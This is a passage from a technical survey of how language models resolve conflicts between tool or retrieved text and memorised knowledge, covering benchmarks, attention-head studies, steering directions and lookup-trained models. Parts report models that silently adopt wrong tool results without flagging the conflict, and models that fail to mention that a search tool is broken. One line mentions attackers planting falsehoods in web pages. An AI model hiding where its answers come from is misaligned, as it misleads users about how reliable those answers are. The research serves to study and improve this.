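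The models also gave users no warning of the conflict. Two annotators read 120 replies to incorrect tool results and found none that acknowledged a disagreement between the tool and the model's own answer, which puts the true rate below about 3% at 95% confidence. The count was 11 out of 118 on an earlier version of the benchmark, but that version used different questions and marking rules. The prompts asked for the final answer in a fixed format, which may have discouraged explanations. In 100 sample conflicts, other annotators generally wanted the assistant to mention the disagreement instead of silently choosing a side.

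Several of the other results depend on how the material was presented. When the team presented the same wrong answer as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen repeated it 35 points less often and the instruction-tuned Llama 11 points less often, while the other three models showed no clear change. Studies that use only passages may therefore underestimate how often some models follow tool results. Rewording the instructions caused a 7 to 15 point change in how often a model kept its correct answer, enough to alter which model looked best.

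Varlamov and colleagues tested one larger model, a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. It kept its correct answer in 21% of conflicts, slightly more than the smaller models, but declined to answer after only 44% of error messages. One model from a different generation can't establish whether size helps. The study included no commercial models.

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, measured how often such disagreements arise when nobody plants them. They put each question to a model twice, once with instructions to use only its own knowledge and once with instructions to use only tools. The questions came mainly from mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. The two answers differed in 14.1% of cases for GPT-4o and in 83.2% for a small Llama 3 model tuned for tool use. (The paper gives an average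 of 49.8%, but its figures for the seven models average about 40%.)

Cheng and colleagues' findings are compatible with MemToC's because the experiments measure different things. In MemToC the researchers wrote the tool's reply, whereas Cheng's models had to choose a tool, call it and interpret the result, and could go wrong at any of those steps. The answers Cheng's models gave "from memory" also included mathematics worked out on the spot rather than recalled. Cheng and colleagues report that models still prefer their own answer to the tool's under some conditions. The strong deference to tools in MemToC may therefore be limited to short factual questions with a clean tool reply, and may not extend to long calculations.

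The available evidence on the newest commercial models concerns a missing tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gives the model a task normally requiring a web search, but with a search tool that doesn't work. OpenAI counted how often the model's final message failed to mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, this happened 1.6% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and 77.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Elsewhere, the card reports only a tenfold difference, perhaps because OpenAI revised the test between the two measurements.

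This is a large improvement in honesty about where an answer comes from. With the older model, a user could easily have mistaken an answer from the weights for a search result. But the test never contradicts what the model learned, so it provides no evidence on whether GPT-6 Astra would notice or mention a wrong search result. The small open models in MemToC also handled explicit errors much better than plausible falsehoods.

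### When following the channel is a mistake

A channel can be wrong about most facts, so a model that follows its channel isn't always working correctly, though designers often treat it as if it were. The mug's price is an exception because the shop sets the price by writing it in the row. If the row lists 21 dollars, the mug costs 21 dollars, and any different price in the weights is out of date. But if the same database lists the mug's capacity as 350 litres, someone has made a typing error, and a good assistant would question it.

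A model should also accept retrieved text when the world has changed since its training. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the football World Cup. Argentina were the champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before then should accept a retrieved report of the match. It should not accept a false statement that an attacker has planted in a web page, but it can have difficulty telling the two apart. A model that readily accepts fluent evidence is easy to update but also easy to deceive, a danger Xie and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

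How often a model benefits from deferring to a tool depends on how good the tool is and how well the model uses it. By a rough calculation from Cheng and colleagues' figures, when GPT-4o's answers with tools and from memory disagreed, the answer with tools was right about 51% of the time and the answer from memory about 19%; in the rest, typically both were wrong. Always trusting the tool would be the better simple policy for GPT-4o. For QwQ, an open reasoning model, the answer with tools was right in only about 7% of disagreements and the answer from memory in about 44%. Always trusting the tool would give QwQ far fewer right answers than always trusting memory, probably because many of the wrong answers came from badly chosen or badly formed tool calls.

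Training a model to judge between its sources has proved difficult. Varlamov and colleagues fine-tuned their four instruction-tuned models on examples in which sometimes the tool's answer was correct and sometimes a verified answer contradicted it. They counted a method as successful only if the model kept more of its own correct answers without following correct tools less often. Fine-tuning met that standard for two models. One of them, Gemma, kept its correct answer 17.0 points more often and also followed correct tools more often. Mistral kept its correct answer 41.8 points more often but followed correct tools 27.6 points less often, so it had mainly learned to distrust tools. Qwen followed tools more often, whether they were right or wrong.

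Instructions in the prompt had a similar drawback. Asking Llama to judge which source was more likely to be correct made it keep correct answers 32 points more often. But it also made the model decline 54 points less often after a tool error, the one situation it had been handling well. In 19 of the 20 combinations of remedy and model tested, the model declined less often when a tool had failed or a question had no answer. A benchmark that measured only resistance to false tool results would have counted many of these combinations as successes.

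### Why a followed channel can still leave a copy behind

Conflict experiments measure whether a model uses information in the channel. Like any test that only edits the channel, they can't establish that the information is stored nowhere else. The researcher invents the new answer, so it exists only in the channel. In a careful study, the old answer is one the model has already produced from its weights. Leakage concerns a different case, in which the same information may be in both places, and none of the experiment's questions cover that case.

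Even when Claude follows a contradicting sentence 99.1% of the time, its weights are unchanged and may still hold a complete copy of the old information, so Claude may give the memorised answer to the next question. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to erase a customer's address, though it matters little for updating a price.

Varlamov and colleagues found signs of this inside the models. When they probed the internal activations, they found that in two of the four model families, the model's own correct answer was still among the leading candidates while the model was giving the tool's wrong one. In those cases, the correct answer was available, but the model chose the tool's answer at some later point. Counting the outputs can't show which attention heads or neurons (small components of the network) determined that choice.

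A researcher can also make the reverse mistake and conclude from a missing answer that the memory is gone. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues gave models a passage unrelated to the question. ChatGPT chose its memorised answer only 9.8% of the time and "uncertain" 72.0% of the time, although the team had selected questions to which it knew an answer. The team had hoped for "uncertain", since the passage supported no answer, but anyone using this test to look for a residual copy would have missed most of what the model knew. To measure what remains in the weights, a researcher has to remove the passage altogether and ask for the model's own knowledge, as the first step of the conflict experiment does.

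## How a network chooses between its context and its weights

When an assistant reads a row that prices the mug at 21 dollars, its weights still hold the 18 dollars from the old catalogues. Both prices can gain support inside the network before it outputs one. Researchers have traced where that support comes from, mostly using questions about capital cities, and have tried to change which answer the network gives by adjusting small parts of it.

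### Two routes to the next word

A Transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of its input, and every layer adds to these vectors. Attention heads move information between tokens: each head gives the earlier tokens weights that depend on the text, then adds a mixture of what it reads from them to the current token's vector. A feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. For any one token,

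xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ,

where xˡ is the token's vector after layer l, aˡ is the total that the layer's heads add, and mˡ is what the feed-forward block adds. To predict the next word, the model compares the last token's final vector with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary, which gives every word a score. Because the vector is a sum, so is the score, apart from a rescaling step just before the comparison. A researcher can therefore work out how many points each head or block contributed.

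When a model reads "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is", some attention heads attend from the last token to "London" and raise its score. Raising the score of "Warsaw" takes more steps, which *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) describes from earlier research. In the early and middle layers, feed-forward blocks add facts associated with Poland to the vector for "Poland". Heads in later layers then move the relevant fact to the last token.

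The two routes can share parts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identified two heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, that carry the country's name to the last token. One of them, head 0 of layer 10, can't by itself turn a country into its capital and is also active in tasks that depend only on the input. Ortu and colleagues list the same head among those that most strongly promote the copied word.

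### How scaling one head flips the answer

Here are some invented scores for the Polish example.

| Part of the network | London | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Head that copies from the passage | 3 | 0 |
| Head that brings up the memorised capital | 0 | 4 |
| Everything else | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 9 |

The ratio between two words' probabilities is e raised to the difference in their scores. Warsaw leads by one point, so it is about 2.7 times as likely as London, or 73% to 27% if we count only those two words. If a researcher halves the memory head's output, Warsaw drops to 7 points and the percentages swap. Multiplying the original output by −0.7 instead makes the head subtract 2.8 points from Warsaw rather than add 4, and London's probability rises above 99%. Neither intervention changes the passage or removes the information about Poland stored in the network.

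A head could also favor Warsaw over London by lowering London's score instead of raising Warsaw's. In a real network the arithmetic is less simple, because later layers take the altered vector as input and their contributions change too.

### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired countries with the wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts, each with a false statement followed by a question. They took 100 prompts that Pythia-1.4B answered from the statement and 100 that it answered from memory, then calculated how far each of the model's 384 attention heads favoured one city over the other. Memory heads consistently favoured the memorised city, and context heads favoured the city in the prompt.

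The team's most successful adjustment was to multiply the output of a memory head in layer 15 by −0.7. This raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and reduced the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Amplifying the same head raised memorised answers only to 50%, perhaps because the feed-forward blocks also have to supply the fact.

This head is unlikely to control whether the model relies on memorised facts in general. Yu and colleagues examined its weights and found that it mainly promotes geographical words. They also tried the same scaling on CounterFact, a collection of facts about many subjects, including who makes which product. Memorised and copied answers both became less common, and more of the answers were neither.

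Ortu and colleagues used a broader set of facts, with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts. Attention heads affected the outcome more than feed-forward blocks did, and nearly all the competition between the true and false answers took place after the first five layers.

The attention heads that helped the true answer did so mostly by lowering the score of the false one. Two late heads accounted for about 70% of all the head contributions favouring "Apple", the true answer, over "Google", and both attended to the word "Google" and lowered its score. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention weight on the false word by five, true answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised them from 30% to 50%.

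*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and found a flaw in the data. The prompts were supposed to cover only facts the model knew, but GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for just 5,179 of the 10,000. With properly filtered prompts, the main results held for both original models. But in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either that model uses more heads to choose between context and weights, or reading scores from intermediate layers misses the heads that matter.

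The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as adjusting the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer about half the time with no adjustment. Adjusting the heads as well nearly eliminated the false answer, but about a third of the replies were then neither answer, so lowering the copied word's score doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the memorised one.

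Results also varied by subject. More than half the original prompts concerned vehicles or computing, where a product's name often contains the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". After the adjustment, true answers outnumbered false ones in only three subject areas, including vehicles and computing. Much of what looked like recall may have been the model copying the maker's name from the product's name.

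### Heads that change roles

Yu and Ortu each used prompts with a single false sentence. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared that with a coherent passage that argues for the same falsehood. They switched off heads in Gemma-2B one at a time and measured how the probability of the false answer changed. The results for the four heads with the largest effect on the single-sentence prompts were as follows.

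| Head switched off | Change with one false sentence | Change with a coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

All four heads suppressed the false answer when the context was one sentence, but two of them promoted it when the context was a passage. Li and colleagues describe this as context heads becoming memory heads. By the definition above, memory heads became context heads, but the heads change roles either way. A designer who found these heads with short test sentences and adjusted them permanently could make the model worse at handling a real document.

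Adjustments can also partly cancel out. When its context contained a coherent false passage, Gemma gave the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though switching off any one of them alone increased the probability.

Li and colleagues explain both results with a two-layer model that has one head per layer and learns two tasks, recalling facts and copying words. They prove that it can do both perfectly with a second-layer head that serves both tasks, and that in a simplified setting ordinary gradient descent produces such a head. When an input calls for both tasks at once, the model recalls the fact if

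e^(C₂) · C₄ > e^(C₁) · C₃,

and otherwise copies the word. C₁ and C₂ are the attention scores that the head gives to the copyable word and to the subject, while C₃ and C₄ measure how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the recalled fact. Both answers come from the same head, so neither is its sole job. If a researcher disables the first layer's head, the second can no longer copy and recalls the fact instead. Disabling the second as well, because it had looked like a context head, removes the very memory that the researcher was trying to bring out.

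Their remedy, Just Run Twice (JuICE), uses four examples to select attention heads, typically five, whose adjustment never hurts under any type of conflict tested. The model first processes the prompt normally while the software saves those heads' outputs. During a second run on the same prompt, the software adds scaled copies of the saved outputs. Because these outputs come from an unadjusted run, adjusting one head can't distort the correction meant for another.

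| Gemma-2B, correct answers averaged over six kinds of fact | No false statement | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Same idea with a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The team selected the heads using only world capitals, yet the method also worked for sports, authors and companies. The effects of some heads therefore carry over between subjects, unlike those of the geographical head in Pythia. But the team chose the strength of the adjustment using separate validation examples.

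The table's right-hand column is also direct evidence that a model can still hold a memorised answer when it follows its input instead. The unaltered model almost never gave the true answer after reading a persuasive false passage, yet JuICE recovered most of the memorised facts without retraining.

### What instruction tuning does to these heads

Researchers often study base models rather than the instruction-tuned models that customers use. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Instruction tuning made all three much less likely to accept a false sentence, but had far less effect on their response to a coherent passage.

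The important heads were mostly the same before and after tuning. Their overlap, the number of heads important at both points divided by the number important at either, was 0.60 for Qwen, 0.74 for Llama and 0.82 for Gemma. Only two or three heads per family changed roles. The connections between components overlapped less, at 0.39 to 0.61. Tuning seems mainly to have changed how strongly existing heads act.

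Pandere's team also tested whether the heads affect the answer or merely correlate with it. They made six adjustments in each of six models and predicted beforehand whether each adjustment would make the model follow the false sentence more or less often. All 36 predictions were right. Suppressing five context heads in base Gemma cut the rate at which it followed the false sentence by 83 percentage points, while disabling five random late heads barely changed it. Suppressing memory heads had a weaker effect, between 4 and 25 points in the base models.

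These results are compatible with heads changing roles. Pandere and colleagues compared a base model with its tuned version on the same kind of prompt, while Li and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt in one model. Designers can probably reuse a list of heads from the base model, but they still have to check what each head does with longer passages.

### Predicting the source from activations

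If a network chooses between its context and its weights before it writes the answer, a probe might detect which one it will use. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), Tighidet and colleagues gave models a statement that contradicted what they had learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", then had them complete the same sentence. Probes trained on the models' activations predicted whether the answer came from the statement or from memory, with a success rate of up to 87% for Pythia-1.4B. Probes trained on one group of relations also worked on others.

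A probe like this might help an auditor tell where an answer came from without editing the database. But like other conflict experiments, this one covers only cases in which the two sources disagree. When they agree, nobody has a correct label for which one the model used, so the probe's accuracy there is unknown. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the signal to choose its answer.

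*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) looks for a cause in entropy neurons. A neuron is a single unit of a feed-forward block. Entropy neurons are in the last layer and mostly write in directions that have no direct effect on the final comparison with the vocabulary. They can still change the model's confidence without greatly changing how it ranks words. Earlier research had connected them with heads that copy from the context, which suggested that the neurons might restrain copying.

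The team replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average value and counted how many answers changed source. In Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, doing this to 12 entropy neurons changed the source of 1.0% of answers, more than for nearly all of 100 random sets of 12 neurons. The effect was small across five models, ranging from 0.1% to 1.0% of answers.

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context in favour of memory. Their figures support the claim about copying better than the claim about memory. In Llama-3-8B, ablating these neurons switched 6.2% of the answers that had matched neither source to the context's answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. But it switched only 0.5% of memorised answers, fewer than the 0.9% for random neurons. GPT-2 and Pythia showed the same pattern. In these models, the neurons mostly affected answers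 that had matched neither source.

The size of the effect also depended on the replacement value. When the team set the neurons in Llama-3-8B to an unusually high value rather than to their average, 99.5% of answers changed source. A change that large probably reflects damage to the model more than the neurons' normal role.

### A division of labour between layers

Single heads and neurons vary from case to case, but larger stages of the computation look more regular. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) studied how models find an answer in a text when nothing contradicts it. They built 15 sets of tasks, from questions about stories to programming, and tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

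One experiment used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, one prompt might ask for the city in a story set in Valencia, and another for the main character in a story about Bob in Paris. The researchers copy the last token's vector from the Valencia run into the Paris run at a chosen layer and let the model continue.

In Pythia-2.8B, copying the vector from one prompt into a second before layer 13 did not change the model's answer, "Bob". Copying it after layer 27 carried over the first prompt's answer, "Valencia". Copying it around layers 15 and 16 made the model answer "Paris", which was the answer to neither prompt. The vector at that point contained the request for a city, and the later layers applied it to the story in the second prompt. The same pattern appeared in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task.

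The parts that carry out the search were much less uniform. Variengien and Winsor found heads in Pythia-2.8B that helped retrieve a story's city only when the city was a particular one, such as Cusco. A researcher who tested a single city could easily mistake such a head for the general mechanism.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, make the strongest case that the choice between context and memory also has a common control. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on conflicting prompts that included an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. Patching the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse which instruction the model followed, and later layers then fetched the matching answer. The team next searched layer 16 for a single direction u, a vector of length 1, that carried the instruction. They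 replaced the activation vector h with

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c·u,

which removes whatever h contains along u and puts in a fixed amount c. Setting c to 6 made the model use the context, and −6 made it use memory.

When the team deleted the instruction from the prompt and set only this number, the fine-tuned model gave the right answer for both settings on 83% of questions, compared with 95% with the instruction included. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the ordinary instruction-tuned model, which wasn't trained on the task. It also worked in the base model when the prompt included ten examples, but the base model scored zero without them. The team found comparable directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B, but had to locate each one separately.

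This is good evidence that one number can control the choice, but weaker evidence that it normally does, because the team found the direction by contrasting explicit instructions, and an ordinary retrieved passage doesn't come with any. Minder and colleagues also report that the control works best when the model can copy the answer directly, so it would probably be more reliable for the price of one mug than for the price of four, which the assistant has to calculate from the row.

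### Conflicts within memory

Sometimes the weights contain two answers. One old catalogue may have listed the mug at 18 dollars and another at 16, and if the database is down, the assistant can use only those prices. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created this situation in *Where Knowledge Collides* by training four models on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the data included two contradictory biographies that gave, for example, different universities. They also trained a clean copy of each model on data with only one biography per person.

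In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, certainty about the answer rose at the same rate in both copies until about layer 40. It then kept rising in the clean copy and fell in the other. The other three models showed the same pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues also found a late change when a passage conflicted with what a model had memorised, with the memorised and contextual answers separating clearly only in the second half of the network in every model family they examined.

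Pham's team then transferred activations from the clean copy into the conflicted one, using the 30 heads that contributed most in each case. This changed the answer to the intended one 68% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. For facts about real people and events, the range was only 35% to 61%. Heads that supported just one of the two answers were rarer for these facts, perhaps because the names had already appeared many times in the models' original training data.

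Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that settle such conflicts in general. They selected the heads that were among the main contributors in at least half the cases. Transferring these alone changed 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of answers about real ones. They think it more likely that separate sets of components retrieve each fact and the stronger signal determines the answer. Their search was coarse and left out the feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't rule out a shared mechanism.

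Many models choose late between context and weights, and read a request separately from fetching its answer. No particular head or neuron has yet proved as general. Changes in phrasing are an especially hard test for any proposed switch between context and weights. Fouilhé and colleagues found that in Qwen3-14B, changing a question-and-answer format to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" shifted reliance on memory by 95 percentage points, more than the 80 points given in the paper's abstract. A shop could probably find an adjustment that makes its assistant follow the price row in its own tests, but would have to check it again for every new way customers phrase their questions.

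## Does an external fact store keep facts out of the weights?

A shop can adjust its assistant's attention heads until the assistant follows the price row, but last year's price is still in the weights. To keep a price out of the weights altogether, developers have to act while the model is still learning from the catalogues. A database can help, but only if developers build it into the training.

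### Connecting a store to a finished model

Connecting a store to a finished model leaves its weights as they were. An early design of this kind is kNN-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020. It searches a store for passages that resemble the text so far, checks which token came next in each, and mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

p(next token) = λ · p_store + (1 − λ) · p_model.

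Setting λ to zero restores the original model and everything it had memorised.

Two other early designs built retrieval into pretraining. REALM (2020) trained a retriever together with the language model, and RETRO (2022) let the model's layers read passages from a very large store. Retrieval could keep some facts out of the weights, because training pushes a model less to memorise an answer it can copy from a passage. But neither design left the retrieved facts out of the loss, and RETRO's results are weak evidence about memorising. Norlund and colleagues (2023) found that most of RETRO's improvement came from wording that the store shared with the test text, which a model can copy without having memorised any less.

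Singh and colleagues measured how much a store adds to models that have already learned from ordinary text. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, gave each model stores of different sizes, and fitted the loss on the correct answer with

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · (D/10N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + η · R/10⁹).

N is the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens and R the number of tokens in the store. P(N, D) is the loss without a store, so everything after the minus sign is the benefit of retrieval. The fitted δ and ζ were positive on seven of nine benchmarks, so the benefit shrank as models grew and as they saw more text per parameter. One would expect this if the larger and better-trained models already had more of the answers in their weights. But on most of the multiple-choice tests, retrieval improved accuracy more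 in the larger models, perhaps because they make better use of the retrieved passages.

The store didn't have to be large. In the median case, one token per parameter was enough to get 91% of the largest gain. Singh and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately divide their text into a part for the model to learn and a part for it to look up. Their experiment divided the corpus by passage, but a more ambitious approach divides the text within each sentence.

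### Training a model to look facts up

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) describes the final version of the database model from earlier sections, called a limited memory language model (LMLM). The example below shows how the method would handle a catalogue sentence about the mug.

1. *Mark the facts.* GPT-4o marks the facts in a small sample of passages, in the form (subject, relation) → value. A second model filters out bad marks, and a third learns from the cleaned sample and marks the rest of the corpus. "The blue ceramic mug costs 18 dollars" gives (blue ceramic mug, price) → 18 dollars.
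2. *Fill the database.* Each marked fact becomes a row. The team's Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens produced 54.6 million rows.
3. *Write the lookups into the text.* The sentence becomes "The blue ceramic mug costs [look up: blue ceramic mug, price → 18 dollars] 18 dollars."
4. *Leave the returned values out of the loss.* The model then trains on the new text with

L(θ) = − Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

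where xₜ is the token at position t. The mask mₜ is 0 for the returned value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else.

The request itself counts towards the loss, so the model learns when to make a request and what to put in it. When the finished model runs, the software pauses at each request, finds the closest matching row and inserts the value.

The price appears twice in the new sentence, and the mask removes only the first "18 dollars" from the loss. The second still counts fully, but the model can copy it from a few tokens earlier, so training puts little pressure on the model to memorise it. The method therefore needs both the mask and the returned value. Without the mask, the model would be under strong pressure to predict the price inside the lookup. Without the returned value, it would be under the same pressure just after the lookup.

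Looking facts up also made the rest of the text easier to predict. Across four model sizes, perplexity was on average 1.98 points lower than for ordinary models trained on the same text. Zhao and colleagues also ranked facts by how much a lookup helped and trained models that looked up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% of them. Perplexity and factual accuracy kept improving as the share rose. However, training the largest model took 1.72 times as much computation as ordinary pretraining, and marking up the corpus took more computation than the ordinary training run.

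The fixed form of these rows limits what the database can hold. "The potter stopped making the mug because the kiln cracked" doesn't fit neatly into a subject, a relation and a value. Co-LMLM, the continuous-query version by Feldman and colleagues, stores free-form pieces of text instead and searches them with vectors rather than words. When the model produces a marker that opens a fact, the software takes the last layer's activation vector at that marker as the query and retrieves the stored text whose vector is closest.

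To teach the model useful queries, the team paired each marked fact with a question that it answers, such as "How much does the blue ceramic mug cost?" Training pulls the query vector f at the fact towards the vector q of its own question and away from the other questions in the batch. For fact i, the loss in one direction is

− log [ exp(fᵢ · qᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ · qₖ / τ) ],

with τ set to 0.07. Suppose a fact's similarity to its own question is 0.8 and its similarity to two other questions is 0.6 and 0.5. The fraction is then about 0.93, so this fact adds little to the loss. The team averages this with the same calculation from question to fact, multiplies the result by 0.25 and adds it to the masked loss. The query is a list of numbers that people can't read directly, but the text that comes back is readable, and an auditor can trace it to its source document.

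### Switching the database off

Both teams disabled the lookups and repeated their tests to find out what these models still store in their weights. In T-REx, a model completes factual statements, and TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions. The PopQA questions used here are about rarely viewed subjects. FactScore measures the share of correct claims in a generated biography. The ordinary models have the same size and design as the lookup models and were trained on the same text without lookups.

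| Model and test | Lookups on | Lookups off | Ordinary model | On minus off | Ordinary minus off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, 382M parameters: T-REx | 58.1 | 38.5 | 52.0 | 19.6 | 13.5 |
| LMLM, 382M: FactScore | 31.9 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 19.1 | 1.2 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M: T-REx | 47.4 | 27.4 | 46.3 | 20.0 | 18.9 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M: TriviaQA | 31.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 25.4 | 1.5 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M: PopQA | 46.5 | 13.5 | 16.2 | 33.0 | 2.7 |
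| Co-LMLM, 360M: FactScore | 34.2 | 18.7 | 10.0 | 15.5 | −8.7 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M, trained on 90B tokens of web text: TriviaQA | 36.9 | 9.2 | 18.6 | 27.7 | 9.4 |

Both teams emphasise the drop from the first column to the second, which shows that the models depend on the store. Feldman and colleagues also conclude from it that their training moves factual knowledge out of the weights and into the store, but the drop would be just as large if the weights held as much as an ordinary model's and the store added more on top. Testing their conclusion requires comparing the second column with the third. If the ordinary model does better than the one with its store switched off, the difference roughly measures how much the lookups kept out of the weights.

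The two comparisons give very different results. Every model in the table depends heavily on its store, losing 15 to 33 points when lookups are turned off. But the amount of knowledge kept out of the weights ranges from 18.9 points on T-REx to below zero on FactScore. In the smaller training run, turning off lookups lowered the TriviaQA score by 25.4 points, but only 1.5 of those points reflect knowledge that an ordinary model would have had. The other 23.9 come from facts that the ordinary model never learned. The ordinary model scored only 7.5, so there was little knowledge to keep out of the weights.

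Training on 90 billion tokens of web text gives a better test, because the ordinary model then learned enough to score 18.6. The relief rose to 9.4 points, so the method kept out about half of the ordinary score. The switched-off score also rose, from 6.0 to 9.2, which suggests that some of the extra text went into the weights despite the mask. On PopQA and T-REx, the switched-off model gained slightly more from the extra text than the ordinary one did (3.8 points against 2.7, and 5.9 against 4.2). These gains may come from better guessing rather than memorised facts, but they give no sign that more data makes the separation cleaner.

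The negative result on FactScore is harder to interpret because FactScore measures precision, so a model can raise its score by making safer claims. The original LMLMs also had inconsistent results on this test. With the database off, two of the four sizes beat their ordinary counterparts and two did worse. On T-REx, all four did worse, by 8.5 to 13.5 points.

T-REx has a weakness too, because its main score accepts the right word anywhere among the first five. In the earlier version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues also reported a stricter score that counts only the first token. The 382M model with its database scored 34.6 on it, and the ordinary model scored 34.5. They didn't publish this score with the database switched off.

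For a designer who only wants correct answers, connecting a store to a finished model can work just as well. When Feldman and colleagues gave the ordinary 90-billion-token model passages from Wikipedia, it scored 42.5 on TriviaQA, compared with 36.9 for Co-LMLM. But Co-LMLM was far ahead on PopQA, scoring 50.6 against 33.9. Its main advantage over ordinary retrieval is that it may let designers control what the weights contain, which is why the switched-off comparison matters.

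### What the switched-off score leaves out

The switched-off score of 38.5 on T-REx includes good guesses as well as memorised facts. The score of a model that had never seen the facts is the floor, and neither team measured it for these benchmarks. With a floor F, the share of the ordinary model's factual knowledge that remains in the weights is

(switched-off score − F) / (ordinary score − F).

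If the floor on T-REx, meaning the score of a model trained on text without these facts, were 20, the 382M model would have kept (38.5 − 20)/(52.0 − 20), or 58%, of what an ordinary model memorises. If the floor were 35, it would have kept 21%. The published scores are compatible with either floor. Measuring it would require training a third model.

The way the teams disable lookups may also hide facts that are in the weights. Feldman and colleagues lowered the score of the lookup markers so far that the model could never produce them. During training, however, a specific name or date nearly always followed a lookup, so blocking the markers forces the model to write a kind of sentence it has rarely seen and may write badly. Similarly, Shop C's assistant quoted prices only after a successful lookup, although it had memorised the prices.

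Ignoring the floor makes the residue look larger than it is, while blocking the lookups can make it look smaller. A fairer test would first use unrelated facts to teach the switched-off model to answer without lookups, then ask it about the facts in question.

### Adding lookups to a model that already has the facts

Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, avoided much of the second problem. They took finished Qwen3 models and fine-tuned them on about 37,000 synthetic paragraphs with lookups to YAGO, a public knowledge base of 109 million facts. As in the LMLM method, they left the returned values out of the loss. But they replaced the value with a failure signal in 10% of the lookups, so the models learned to continue from memory when a lookup failed. They switched the store off by making every lookup fail.

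| PopQA accuracy | Store connected | Every lookup fails | Same model before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B parameters | 78.6% | 17.7% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 79.0% | 21.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 80.9% | 24.7% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 80.6% | 27.2% | 27.3% |

These models depend on their store far more than the LMLMs do, with drops of 53 to 61 points. But the last two columns are nearly the same, so the weights seem to contain about as much as they did before. The comparison isn't perfect, because KARLA's software also adds a short description of each subject to the question, apparently even when the lookups fail, and this may help a little. Still, the result is expected, because leaving a value out of the loss keeps training from adding that fact to the weights but doesn't remove facts already there.

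KARLA is still very good at updating facts. Crespin and colleagues chose 400 subjects and gave each one all the facts of another subject of the same type, so that Paris might get London's population and area. Without any retraining, the 4B model gave the new answer to 96.1% of 1,072 questions. An ordinary model with the same facts in its input gave the new answer 87.3% of the time, and only 77.8% for the most popular quarter of subjects, where KARLA scored 95.6%. The method is therefore suitable for updating a shop's prices, but not for erasing a customer's address.

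### Deleting a fact by deleting its row

Erasure is easier to test with invented facts, because researchers can control everything the model has seen. TOFU, a standard benchmark, has 200 fictional authors with 20 questions about each. In the version Zhao and colleagues used, a model learns about all 200, then has to forget ten of them. It is compared with a second model that learned about only the other 190. A statistical test gives a p-value, roughly the probability of seeing a difference this large if the two models behaved alike. By convention, forgetting counts as successful if the p-value is above 0.05.

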